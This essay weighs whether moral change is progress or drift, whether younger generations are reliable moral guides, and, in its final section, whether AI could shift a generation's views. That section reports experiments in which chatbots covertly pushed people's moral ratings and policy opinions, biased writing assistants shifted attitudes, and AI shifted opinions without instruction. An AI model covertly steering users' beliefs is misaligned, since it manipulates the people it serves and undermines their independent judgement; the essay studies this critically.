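Huemer accepts that most people absorb their moral views, but he denies that this makes the views worthless. He knows that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, although he has never examined the evidence and could not explain the calculation. He trusts his society's experts, just as people in the Middle Ages trusted theirs when they came to believe that an imbalance of bodily fluids caused disease. Huemer thinks his own belief counts as knowledge because his society reached it by a reliable method. Likewise, a young person who absorbs the view that slavery is wrong can know that it is wrong, provided her society reached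 that view by a reliable method.

This moves the problem from the individual to the culture. If young people's views are only as good as the process that produced them, defenders of those views need a reason to think the process tends toward the truth. They might point to history, which seems to be full of moral improvement.

### The drift objection

Moral drift would also look like improvement to the people living at the end of it. The objection runs as follows:

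1. People judge earlier values by the values they hold now.
2. Their present values are the end point of all the changes that came before.
3. The further back they look, the more changes separate them from the people they are judging, so earlier values tend to differ more from their own and to look worse.
4. This would be so whether the changes had followed the moral truth or wandered at random.
5. An observation is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false.
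6. The appearance of progress is about as likely under drift as under real progress, so it is no evidence of progress.

A simple model shows how strong the illusion of progress can be. Suppose morality consists of ten yes-or-no questions, and each generation picks one at random and reverses its answer. On average, the final generation agrees with its parents on 9 questions, with people two generations back on 8.2, five generations back on 6.6 and ten generations back on 5.5. Its historians would see steady movement toward the answers they consider right, though every change was random. Historians five generations earlier would have seen equally steady movement toward a different set of answers.

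The objection doesn't prove there has been no progress. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) describe someone who learns that a pill made her believe baobab trees are native to Australia. Her belief could still be true, but she has lost her reason for holding it.

Standards that apply to the result are the most open to the objection that drift produced them. Huemer concedes that it seems illegitimate to use the moral beliefs a culture has given us to show that the culture is a good guide to morality. Anderson's approach is meant to avoid this problem, and it partly succeeds, because people who disagree about marriage can still agree that better information improves judgement. But the approach also requires that everyone affected take part as an equal, which is a liberal value that drift might have produced too. The same difficulty arises for human rights.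 Buchanan and Powell argue that people can best judge whether these rights are progress in a society that already respects them to some extent, and a sceptic could call that circular.

To answer the objection, a defender of progress has to find something in the historical record that drift would make unlikely.

### Convergence between societies

Huemer argues that moral change does not look random because the changes fit together, have continued in the same direction for centuries, and have affected nearly every society. If eight societies drifted independently on a yes-or-no question, the chance of all eight ending up with the same answer would be 1 in 128. Agreement on many questions would be far less likely.

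This reply works only if the societies reached their answers independently. If seven of the eight copied the eighth, their agreement is no stronger evidence than a single case. Empires, trade and mass media have linked most of the world, so the number of independent cases may be small.

The argument also requires that the changes had no common cause unrelated to moral truth. Huemer thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if separate economic or political causes had ended slavery, given women the vote and made war seem less glorious. But if people become more inclusive when they feel less threatened by outsiders, as Buchanan and Powell propose, then greater safety could have made societies more liberal on all these issues at once. Huemer considers a similar idea, that people might be disposed to become liberal when they are secure and prosperous, and objects that the aristocrats of the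 past were both and still oppressed everyone else. This is a fair objection to an explanation based on personal comfort, but it is weaker against one based on fear of outsiders, because rich people can feel that fear as strongly as poor people.

Finally, present values must not determine which changes go on the list. Huemer finds it hard to think of an issue on which attitudes have moved in an illiberal direction. But people with liberal values may find it easiest to recall liberal changes and to regard them as important.

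Convergence supports same-sex marriage only indirectly, to the extent that same-sex marriage fits the wider trend toward equality. Huemer observes that people raised in strongly Christian or Islamic communities today often condemn homosexuality, but would more likely have accepted it if they had been born in ancient Greece. Attitudes to homosexuality have therefore not moved steadily in one direction, and societies have not yet converged.

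### Factual errors

Moral views often depend on factual claims, which people can check without first settling the moral question. Buchanan and Powell list several failed predictions, such as that same-sex marriage would damage the institution of marriage and that interracial marriage would lead to social chaos. If newer views rest on fewer factual errors than the views they replaced, random drift is a poor explanation for the change, because it should add errors about as often as it removes them.

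Unjust rules can also make false beliefs look true. Where women are not allowed to study, they have little chance to show what they can do, and their lack of achievement then seems to justify the ban. People may not discover the error until they relax the rule.

This reply works only if the old view depended on the mistake. Someone who opposes same-sex marriage because of scripture has made no prediction that could fail, and someone who opposed it first and looked for harmful consequences afterwards may look for others if the first ones don't appear. The prediction also has to be clear enough to test. If "damage" means that fewer couples will marry, statistics can settle the matter. If it means that marriage will no longer be only between a man and a woman, the prediction is true by definition, and the dispute is a moral one again.

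Enough time must also have passed for bad consequences to appear. Buchanan and Powell warn that a rule can have benefits that are hard to see. They suggest that even a harsh norm against having children outside marriage might protect women overall in an unjust society that gives single mothers no support. They therefore favour dropping norms in stages, as when some jurisdictions legalise gay marriage before others, so that people can see what happens and reverse the change if necessary.

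This reply is the most useful one for same-sex marriage, because the predictions were specific to it and both sides can examine the results. But the reply only removes an argument against same-sex marriage and does not prove that it is right. The reply is strongest when combined with the widely shared principle that people should be free to do what harms nobody.

### Explaining the other side's mistake

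Suppose people who came to accept same-sex marriage can explain why they used to oppose it, while opponents have no comparable explanation of why anyone supports it. That would be evidence of progress, because there would be no reason to expect this difference if values had only drifted.

Huemer makes a similar argument about liberal values in general. Culture and natural selection would lead people to believe that their own group is superior, or that conquest is glorious, whether or not these beliefs were true. Those pressures do not favor belief in the equality of all people, so he thinks this belief is more likely to come from reflection. Buchanan and Powell mention a similar explanation for rules against homosexuality, which may have spread because they raised birth rates in small societies that needed children to survive.

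The asymmetry argument fails if opponents have an equally good explanation, and they can argue that supporters may have copied a fashionable view. To choose between the explanations, we need independent evidence of what changed people's minds and whether it made their judgement better or worse. Lee and Mutz's panel provides some evidence against the idea that people simply copied leaders, though not against the idea that they copied friends. The effect of having a gay friend or relative also suggests that some people were opposed because they didn't know how the old rule affected gay people.

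An opponent can answer that affection for a friend distorts judgement too. Kitcher would disagree, since he counts sympathy among the conditions of good moral inquiry. Who is right depends partly on whether gay people's interests deserve the same weight as anyone else's. Many opponents of same-sex marriage accept that moral premise, so the argument has some force for them. If the argument is right, Republicans who have turned against same-sex marriage since 2022 should mostly have done so for reasons other than getting to know more gay couples, which researchers could check.

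## Are younger generations a reliable moral guide?

If moral progress sometimes arrives with new cohorts, it may seem sensible to treat young people's moral views as better than their elders'. People reason this way informally when they ask which of today's habits their grandchildren will condemn. Deference to younger cohorts means giving the moral views of the young extra weight because they are more likely to be right. The case for it can be put in five steps:

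1. On past reforms that most people now count as progress, the young were ahead of their elders.
2. The young are less attached to inherited views, so they judge those views with less bias.
3. The young know more of the people whom the old rules harm.
4. These two advantages explain why the young were ahead, and the young still have them.
5. So where the young differ from their elders today, the young are more likely to be right.

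People often confuse this argument about accuracy with one about fairness, which is that the young will live longest with the result. Someone aged twenty may spend sixty years under a new law, and someone aged eighty perhaps ten. That may be a good reason to give the young more say, but it doesn't make their moral views more likely to be right.

The two arguments also favour the young on different questions. The argument from accuracy would favour them even on how nursing homes should treat residents who are already ninety. The argument from fairness gives them no extra say there, because the residents will live with the decision.

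### Were the young usually ahead?

Surveys support the first premise, that the young lead moral change, for some recent reforms. In every period that Kranjac and Wagmiller studied, newer cohorts were more accepting of same-sex relations than older ones. Vaisey attributes most of the change in views on interracial marriage to generational replacement, which implies that the young led that change too. There is no comparable evidence for the abolition of slavery or votes for women, because regular opinion polling began only in the 1930s.

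Even a perfect record would be misleading, because people list only the reforms that won and that they still approve of. When a view spreads through generational replacement, younger cohorts must have held it more often than older ones, so the young will appear to have led every reform that won this way. Judging their reliability requires knowing how often they were right in all their moral disagreements with their elders, including those over causes that failed or that their own children dropped.

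If the young broke with their elders on 20 moral questions over a century, and later generations kept the new view on 8, a historian who looked only at those 8 reforms would find the young ahead every time, although most of their new views did not last. The Chinese students who joined Mao Zedong's Red Guards in 1966 and attacked their teachers also broke with their elders on moral questions, but few people would now count their campaign as a reform.

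The remembered successes of the young on same-sex relations, interracial marriage and the role of women may also share causes. Newer cohorts had more schooling and were less religious, and changes like these could have pushed their views in the same direction on all three issues. Adjusting for such traits nearly halved the replacement effect that Kranjac and Wagmiller found. To the extent that the three cases share causes, they provide less evidence that the young are a reliable moral guide than three independent successes would.

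If schooling and secularisation put the young ahead in past moral disputes, that record is a guide to a new dispute only if those causes still operate and are relevant to it. The next cohort may differ from its elders mainly in something else, such as the media it grew up with.

### Openness to good and bad ideas

Decent evidence supports half of the second premise, that the young are easier to change, but this doesn't show that they change for the better. Suppose the young adopt half of the new moral ideas they meet and their elders adopt a tenth, and neither group can tell good ideas from bad ones. The share of good ideas among the young's new views will then match the share in circulation, whether that is 70% or 30%. Their openness determines how many new views they adopt, but not what share of those views is right.

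A defender of deference could answer that the young *can* tell the difference, because they have less invested in the old view. That is plausible where the old view served the people who held it. But older people have more experience. Someone who has raised children, or watched an earlier reform go wrong, has evidence that a twenty-year-old lacks.

Being less attached to the past also doesn't make people impartial. The young Democrats and young Republicans in Keskintürk's study were all at the supposedly open age, but they responded to the killing of George Floyd differently depending on their party.

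### Knowing the people affected

The third premise is strongest for same-sex marriage. PRRI's *Mapping Support for LGBTQ Rights Across the 50 States*, based on interviews with more than 22,000 American adults in 2025, found that 20% of those under 30 identified as gay, lesbian, bisexual, transgender or similar, against 4% of those aged 65 and over. Young people are therefore much more likely to have LGBTQ friends their own age, and this kind of contact mattered most in Lee and Mutz's panel.

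On other subjects the advantage disappears or reverses. Older people know more of the people affected by rules on assisted dying or dementia care, so the third premise would be a reason to defer to them. On the treatment of women, knowing those affected can hardly give either generation an advantage, because men of every age have mothers and female colleagues. Some of the most widely reported evidence against deferring to the young concerns the treatment of women.

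### Young men's views on marriage

Ipsos' *International Women's Day 2026* (2026) reports a survey that the polling company carried out with King's College London. It covered 23,268 people in 29 countries between 24 December 2025 and 9 January 2026. Generation Z, or Gen Z, means people born from about 1997 to 2012. The share of each generation who agreed with two statements about marriage was as follows:

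| Statement | Group | Gen Z | Millennials | Generation X | Baby boomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wife should always obey her husband | Men | 31% | 29% | 21% | 13% |
| | Women | 18% | 19% | 13% | 6% |
| A husband should have the final word on important decisions | Men | 33% | 28% | 23% | 17% |
| | Women | 19% | 19% | 14% | 6% |

Most Gen Z men did not agree with either statement, but they were about twice as likely to agree as baby boomer men. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the argument for deference.

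Someone who believes that wives should obey their husbands could welcome these figures as a sign that the young are rediscovering a truth. Most people who defend deferring to the young can't, because the reforms they cite for their first premise usually include equality between the sexes. On this question, they have to give up either that list of reforms or the rule of siding with the young.

The survey's significance depends partly on whether the gap is an age effect or a cohort effect, which a single survey cannot determine. The youngest men in the sample were 16, and presumably few of them had been married. Perhaps boomers also expected obedience at that age and changed their minds after living with a wife. If so, today's young men may do the same. The finding would then be weak evidence of where society is heading, but it would still be a reason not to defer to young men, because they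 would hold a view that they will reject with experience. If the gap is a cohort effect, it will last, and generational replacement will make the view more common.

*That gender survey is BS*, a critique by the Australian newsletter Zee Feed (2026), points out that Ipsos published no figures on how each generation's answers have changed. Ipsos has repeated some of its other questions since 2019, and in 23 of 24 countries, more people now think that equal rights for women have gone far enough. This looks like a period effect, but those results are not split by generation either.

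Zee Feed mainly objects that Ipsos reports results by country and by generation, but not by generation within each country. In Indonesia, 66% of respondents agreed that a wife should always obey her husband, compared with 4% in Sweden. If the generational figures pool respondents from all countries, a different mix of countries in each generation could create a generational gap that doesn't exist within any country.

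Suppose a survey covers two countries. In the first, 60% of men of every age want wives to obey, and in the second, 10% do. The first country has a younger population, so it supplies 300 young men and 100 old ones, while the second supplies 100 young men and 300 old ones. In the combined results, 190 of the 400 young men (48%) and 90 of the 400 old men (23%) want wives to obey. Young men therefore appear twice as likely as old men to hold this view, although age makes no difference in either country.

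This problem goes away if Ipsos calculated a figure for each country and then weighted the countries equally, as its label "29-country average" suggests. The 18-point gap between Gen Z and boomer men must then be fairly widespread, because if it came only from the nine countries where more than a fifth of all respondents agreed with the statement, it would have to average 58 points across them. The gap could still be much larger in Indonesia or India than in Sweden, and it may be absent in some countries.

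Ipsos warns that its samples in 13 of the countries are more urban, more educated or richer than the population, which raises further doubts. Where few older people use the internet, the older people who answer online surveys may be unusually liberal for their age, which would exaggerate the gap.

Fake answers are also a problem. Many online polls let anyone sign up and pay participants for each survey, which attracts people who click through without reading. Pew Research Center found that these respondents often claim to be young, and that errors were on average nearly twice as large for young people and Hispanic people as for the public as a whole. In December 2023, one such poll reported that 20% of American adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew asked its own panel, which it recruits more rigorously, only 3% of under-30s agreed. The television station WPXI reported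 that the figure was about the same for other ages.

Fake answers probably can't explain the whole Ipsos result. If real Gen Z men agreed as rarely as boomer men, about a fifth of the supposed Gen Z men would have to be fake, and all the fakes would have to agree. But Gen Z men also agreed more often than boomer men with statements that suggest the opposite view. More of them called themselves feminists (36% against 27%), and more thought a successful career makes a woman attractive to men (41% against 27%). Either many young men hold an odd combination of views, or some of the gap reflects who was in the sample and how readily they click "agree".

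The survey is therefore reasonable evidence that young men are not reliably ahead on equality between the sexes, though it tells us little about young men in any particular country. It also shows that young people may not share a single view to defer to. Among Gen Z, 54% of women and 36% of men call themselves feminists, a wider gap than in any older generation.

### Same-sex marriage since 2015

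PRRI's figures come from a single country and use the same question in both years, so they avoid some of these problems. Support for same-sex marriage changed as follows:

| Age | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 71% | 67% |
| 30–49 | 56% | 68% |
| 50–64 | 48% | 63% |
| 65 and over | 41% | 61% |

In 2015, support for same-sex marriage was 30 points higher among the youngest adults than among the oldest. By 2025 the gap was 6 points, mostly because older people had become more supportive. For anyone who supports same-sex marriage, that shift counts in favour of the young people of 2015.

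However, the people under 30 in 2025 are mostly different from those under 30 in 2015, who were by then between 28 and 39. The drop from 71% to 67% is between two groups of the same age, so growing older cannot explain it. The drop is small, and PRRI found it mainly among young independents, whose support fell from 75% to 64%. Support rose among young Democrats and held steady among young Republicans.

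Support for laws against discrimination changed more clearly. Between 2015 and 2025, it fell from 80% to 70% among under-30s and from 74% to 50% among young Republicans, but rose from 61% to 74% among people aged 65 and over. Someone who sided with the young where the generations differed would have leaned towards these laws in 2015 and slightly against them in 2025.

It is uncertain how much of their lead the young have lost. Gallup's smaller survey in 2026 still found a 26-point gap on same-sex marriage between adults under 35 and those aged 55 and over, and majorities of the young remain supportive in PRRI's data. *Young Americans' Views on LGBTQ Rights Over Time* (Etengoff, 2025) reports that opposition to same-sex marriage among under-30s varied between 16% and 27% from 2015 to 2024. Opposition peaked in 2019 and again in 2024, which suggests that the young respond to the current political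 climate as other people do.

Cox, Grace and Shields (2026) of the Survey Center on American Life think talk of a backlash is overdone. In *Have Young Americans Turned Against Gay Rights?*, they describe the change as a "recalibration" rather than a collapse. They cite a report that found that men born in the 2000s hold much the same views on same-sex marriage as men born in the 1980s, and are far more liberal than Generation X and boomer men. Young women remain very supportive.

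Cox and his colleagues suggest that some young men doubt the need for further gay rights measures but are not hostile to gay people. Gen Z grew up when companies and the government openly backed gay rights, so gay people may have seemed to need less help. The share of Americans who said that the country had more to do to give gay and lesbian people equal rights fell from half in 2020 to 39% in 2025. This could explain why support for new laws has weakened. It is a less convincing explanation for weaker support for same-sex marriage, which was already legal throughout the decade and so required no new measures.

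Both readings are a problem for the fourth premise. If openness and acquaintance with gay people put the young ahead, Gen Z should be further ahead than Millennials were at the same age, because more Americans now identify as LGBTQ (10% in 2025, up from 4% in 2016). On PRRI's figures Gen Z is slightly behind, and on Cox and colleagues' account men born across a twenty-year span show no progress. A defender can fairly reply that they are claiming only a tendency, which one exception doesn't refute. But establishing a tendency would require counting all the issues, including those on which the young made no progress or went backwards.

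### A generation raised under Nazism

Governments have often tried to steer young people's views, and sometimes succeeded, but the argument so far assumes that no one does. The Nazi government rebuilt the German school curriculum around race and required young people to join the Hitler Youth. In the official handbook for teaching Hitler Youth members, 45 of the 105 pages were about racial ideology.

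*Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) looked for traces of this upbringing half a century later. It used Germany's General Social Survey, which in 1996 and 2006 asked a national sample seven questions about Jews. The analysis included only respondents whose parents and grandparents were German, about 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities. Answers were on a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 was the most hostile.

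The study used two measures of anti-Semitism. The broad one is a person's average answer to all seven questions. The narrow one is the share of "committed anti-Semites", people who answered 6 or 7 on each of three questions: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, whether they are partly to blame for their own persecution, and whether they exploit their status as victims. About 4% of the whole sample met this definition.

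About 10% of people born in the 1930s were committed anti-Semites, more than double the share among people born in the 1920s or the 1940s and almost three times the share among those born after 1950. After adjustment for education, sex and other traits, people born in the 1930s were 5.8 percentage points more likely to be committed anti-Semites than everyone else, whose rate was 3.6%. They also scored 0.35 points higher on the broad measure of anti-Semitism, on which everyone else averaged 3.15.

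People born in the 1920s had gone through the same schools and youth groups, and on the broad measure they too were more hostile. On the narrow measure, only the women born in that decade were. Voigtländer and Voth think this is because many of the most fanatical young men volunteered for the Waffen-SS, the armed branch of the SS, and died in the war. In support, they found that fewer men born in the 1920s had survived in places with a record of attacks on Jews.

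This study separates the effects of age and generation better than most. The share of people with anti-Semitic views was highest among those born in the 1930s and lower among those born earlier or later. If people simply became more anti-Semitic as they aged, the share should have been highest among those born in the 1910s. The 1930s peak is hard to explain without a lasting effect of growing up at that time.

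It is less certain that schooling made these cohorts more anti-Semitic, since the same children also lived through bombing, defeat and occupation. Voigtländer and Voth argue for schooling partly by ruling out other causes. The number of radios, cinema seats and Nazi party members in a town did not predict how much more anti-Semitic its exposed cohorts became. Schools and the Hitler Youth remain the most likely cause, but they reached every town, so there was no unexposed town for comparison.

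The effect was largest where parties campaigning against Jews had won the most votes between 1890 and 1912. This directly challenges the second premise. These young people had taken an inherited prejudice further instead of judging it afresh, because their teachers built on what was already there. They also had less chance than their parents to know Jews as neighbours and classmates, since the regime barred Jewish children from German state schools in 1938.

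Anyone who deferred to young Germans about Jews in 1945 would in effect have been deferring to the Nazi regime that had taught them. A defender of deferring to the young might reply that nobody would include children raised under a dictatorship. That restriction is sensible, but it means that youth alone doesn't justify deference, and the argument needs a further premise about how a cohort acquired its views.

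### Textbooks in China and television in India

Influence can also work through much milder means. Between 2004 and 2010 China introduced new school textbooks, one group of provinces at a time. *Curriculum and ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) used the staggered timing to measure the books' effects. The researchers could compare students who started high school in the same year but had different books because they lived in different provinces. They could also compare students from the same province who started just before and just after the change. Differences between provinces or between years cannot easily explain a result that appears when each province switches.

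Cantoni and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University who had entered high school between 2006 and 2010, according to *Curriculum and ideology*, a VoxEU summary of the research. The government had set out its aims for the new textbooks, including respect for Chinese economic institutions such as state-owned firms, so the researchers could write questions to match each aim. They found that students who had used the new textbooks trusted government officials more, had different views of political participation and democracy in China, and were more sceptical of free markets. The evidence that these students behaved differently was mixed.

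These students attended an elite university, so one might expect them to be harder to influence than most, although they may also have studied their textbooks more closely. They answered while still undergraduates, so the survey can't show whether the effect lasts. But the study shows, as the German one does not, that ordinary schoolbooks can shift a cohort's political views in the direction a government chose, even without a war or compulsory youth movement.

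Many readers will be more comfortable with the changes that followed the arrival of cable television in Indian villages. In *The Power of TV*, Jensen and Oster (2009) compared changes in villages that gained cable with changes in villages that did not. According to NBER's summary, *Cable Television Raises Women's Status in India* (2007), women in the newly connected villages gained autonomy, found wife-beating acceptable in fewer situations and were less likely to want their next child to be a boy. Birth rates also fell, mainly because women spaced their children further apart.

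Some of the effects were as large as the difference associated with about five years of schooling, and they brought attitudes in the villages much closer to those in towns. The women studied were already having children, so television changed the views of adults rather than working through generational replacement.

These changes were improvements by any standard that values equality between the sexes, even though the women did not arrive at them on their own. It is less clear whether the women had learned something. Programmes about women with their own money and jobs may have shown viewers that such lives were possible, which is a reason to reconsider how women should live. Or the programmes may only have made those lives look glamorous, in which case a channel that glamorised obedient wives might have moved attitudes just as far the other way.

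### What an unexplained gap shows

When nobody knows why the young disagree with their elders, the weight their numbers deserve as evidence depends on whether they reached their conclusion independently, as with agreement between societies. Condorcet's jury theorem shows how much difference independence makes. If 1,001 people each have a 55% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and they judge independently, the majority will be right more than 99% of the time. If they all take their answer from the same textbook, and the textbook has a 55% chance of being right, the majority's chance is also 55%, no better than one person's.

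Real cohorts lie somewhere in between, and an observer cannot tell where from the gap alone. Suppose both answers to a moral question seemed equally likely before the survey. If the young disagree with their elders because they learned something, they might have an 80% chance of being right. If they picked up their view from surroundings that had nothing to do with its truth, their chance is still 50%. An observer who thinks these two explanations are equally likely should give the young a 65% chance of being right, and one who thinks there is only a one in ten chance that they learned something should give them 53%. If someone with an interest in the answer taught them their view, their chance could be below 50%.

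So an unexplained gap between generations is very weak evidence that the young are right. It shows that something has affected the two groups differently, even if that is only their age. If the question has a right answer, many people on one side or the other are mistaken, which is a reason to look at the question again and to ask the young why they think as they do.

Their reasons can then be tested on other people. The young Americans of 2015 did well by this test, because older people who got to know gay friends and relatives often came to agree with them. A view has weaker support if it convinces only one cohort and older people still reject it once they have the same facts and experience. The test isn't decisive, since older people can be stubborn or follow the same fashion, but it relies on more than the age of the people who hold the view.

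Researchers can also look for the cause of the gap. Voigtländer and Voth compared people by year of birth, Cantoni and colleagues by province, and Jensen and Oster by village. All three studies relied on an influence that reached only some people, or reached them at different times. AI assistants may not spread that way.

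## Can AI shift the moral views of a generation, and could anyone tell?

Experiments show that talking to an AI system can change what people say about moral and political questions, at least for a while. Nobody knows whether AI can shift the moral views of a whole generation, because the first people to grow up with AI assistants are still children.

### Moral judgements after a short conversation

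In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 54 people at the University of Hong Kong and analysed results from 53 of them (average age 22.8). Each participant read eight scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, or a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. They rated how immoral each one was from 1 to 9, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and rated it again. Two weeks later, 47 of them rated all eight scenarios again.

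In four of the conversations, the chatbot discussed the scenario and tried to change the person's rating without revealing this aim. If the first rating was above 5, the chatbot raised mitigating points, such as the pressure the wrongdoer was under. If the rating was below 5, it emphasised harm and neglected duties. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random. The other four conversations were controls, in which the chatbot talked about neutral subjects such as whether cats or dogs make better pets.

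The average ratings below are for the 26 people who returned after two weeks and had received both kinds of persuasion:

| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Neutral chat | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, but ratings would tend to move that way anyway because of regression to the mean. Someone who gives the manager an 8 while annoyed with their own boss will probably give a lower number on another day. The average stayed flat in the neutral chats, but that doesn't rule out this effect, because those scenarios included both high and low first ratings, whose movements toward the middle could cancel out.

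To check for this, Teng and colleagues split the control ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below it. Neither group changed significantly over the five minutes, but the ratings the chatbot had targeted did. This is good evidence of an immediate effect, although the control ratings may have stayed steady because people remembered the numbers they had just given.

The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Over the next two weeks, the control group's high ratings fell, as regression to the mean would predict, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. The researchers conclude that the persuasion lasted, but the chatbot may only have lowered those ratings sooner to a level they would have reached anyway. Comparing the whole change from first rating to last in the two groups would test this, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.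 Its claim that the effect grew stronger is also doubtful, since the ratings two weeks later did not differ significantly from those just after the conversation.

The participants' views on punishment changed much less consistently than their views on immorality. The researchers had also chosen scenarios that people found moderately immoral and judged with only moderate confidence. Changing someone's rating of a favouritism case is a much smaller shift than changing their view of whether women and men are equals.

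### Persuasion on political questions

Much larger experiments have tested AI's effect on political opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a text conversation changed people's agreement with a British policy proposal, on a scale from 0 to 100. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI systems moved agreement by about 14 points, elite debaters (including four world champions) by 8, and professional canvassers by 7. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers at getting people to donate real money to charity.

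The AI systems seem to have won by supplying more information. Their replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited an AI system to the length and speed of human replies, it did no better than debaters who had practised against AI. Across the experiments, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people could barely tell which partners were giving them false information. So a change of opinion after such a conversation is poor evidence that the new opinion is better founded.

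When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 of the participants again after five to ten months, the AI effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports an earlier pair of studies in which about half of the chatbots' effect remained after a month in Britain, and a third in the United States.

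These participants had also agreed, usually for pay, to sit through an attempt to persuade them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing an opinion they already hold is harder still.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use, with 3,160 people randomly assigned to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the open conversation.

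The 1-point figure reflects both how often the subject came up and how persuasive the chatbot was when it did. Few people chat about economic policy every day. Moral questions may come up much more often, for example when a teenager asks what to do about a friend who lied to her. The result is less reassuring about moral influence than it is about covert political campaigns.

It also matters whether small effects add up. Suppose an assistant moves a group's opinion by 1 point every eight weeks, always in the same direction. If nothing fades, the shift is 6.5 points a year, nearly four times as fast as support for same-sex marriage grew. But only about 14% of the AI effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' study remained after a median of ten months. If each shift fades at a steady rate that fits this figure, about 30% of it disappears every eight weeks, and the total levels off at around 3 points.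 If instead 14% of each shift is permanent and the rest fades, the total keeps growing by about 0.9 points a year, or 9 points in a decade. Researchers cannot tell from one follow-up survey which pattern is right.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies have strong reasons to use it. This is a fair reason to doubt that deliberate AI campaigns have had dramatic effects, but a weaker reason to doubt that ordinary use is slowly shifting people's views, because such a shift could easily go unnoticed.

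### Influence without an attempt to persuade

*The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, found that AI systems shifted people's opinions even when not instructed to. In these uninstructed conversations, the effect was greater among people who had initially disagreed with the AI. Most people who use an AI assistant are likewise talking to a system that has not been instructed to change their minds.

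Talking to AI may also make people less sure of their views. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports experiments in which an AI system tried to strengthen or weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that they could increase it. If this holds for moral views, a generation that talks to AI a lot could become less certain without moving toward any particular position.

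Writing assistants are another possible influence, because they suggest words that people then adopt as their own. The main research on them began with a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and his colleagues, described in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023). More than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those given an assistant that favoured one side were twice as likely as those writing without AI to write one that agreed with the assistant, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

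Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others extended this work in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in March 2026. In two experiments with 2,582 people, participants' attitudes moved toward the positions favoured by an AI writing assistant's suggestions. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, which are moral questions as much as political ones.

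Neuroscience News reports in *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that the shift was no smaller when people were warned about the bias in the suggestions, either before or after they wrote. The suggestions also influenced people more than reading ready-made arguments did, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. The researchers think this is because people who accept a suggestion are in effect writing the biased view themselves.

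*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers another explanation. It found that people writing with AI put less effort into recalling their own ideas and more into judging and developing the ideas on the screen. A student who would have thought of her own objection to the death penalty may instead decide whether a suggested sentence sounds right. This matters particularly for young people, many of whom use AI for schoolwork.

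### How much young people use AI

In autumn 2025, 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 used chatbots, according to McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) in *How Teens Use and View AI*. Some 54% had used them for help with schoolwork, 16% for casual conversation, and 12% for emotional support or advice.

A later survey by the JED Foundation, an American mental health group, gives a much higher figure for personal use. Of more than 5,000 pupils aged 9 to 17, 58% used chatbots for schoolwork, and a similar share turned to them when sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed (Chatterjee, 2026, *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support*).

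The two surveys report similar AI use for schoolwork, so differences in the pupils' overall AI use can't easily explain the gap between 12% and roughly 58%. The wording of the questions probably explains part of it. One 17-year-old told NPR that when she feels overwhelmed, she asks a chatbot to help put her tasks in order. She could answer yes to the JED question without thinking of this as emotional support.

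Many children also start using AI early. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) reports a national survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. Nearly half of those aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot or AI companion, as had more than a third of 9-year-olds, although the most popular services set a minimum age of 13. *More Than Half of Teen AI Chatbot Users Use Them Daily* (Family Online Safety Institute, 2026) reports that 51% of teenagers who use chatbots do so every day.

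These figures don't show how often young people discuss right and wrong with AI. Conversations about a quarrel with a parent or an unfair teacher would often involve moral judgements, but so far researchers have mostly recorded what teenagers use chatbots for, such as homework and companionship.

### What a cohort effect would require

No study has followed people raised with AI assistants to see how their moral views develop. None could have followed them into adulthood yet, because a child who was 8 when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 is only 12 now. The closest research is on mental health. KJZZ's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a forthcoming study that followed middle-school pupils in one American state and found that those who used chatbots for companionship grew lonelier over time.

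AI would have a cohort effect on moral views only if it influenced people in their formative years more than it influenced everyone else. The experiments described above don't test this. Teng and colleagues' participants were young, but the study had no older group for comparison. If assistants change the views of grandparents and grandchildren equally, the result is a period effect, which could be large but would not open a gap between generations.

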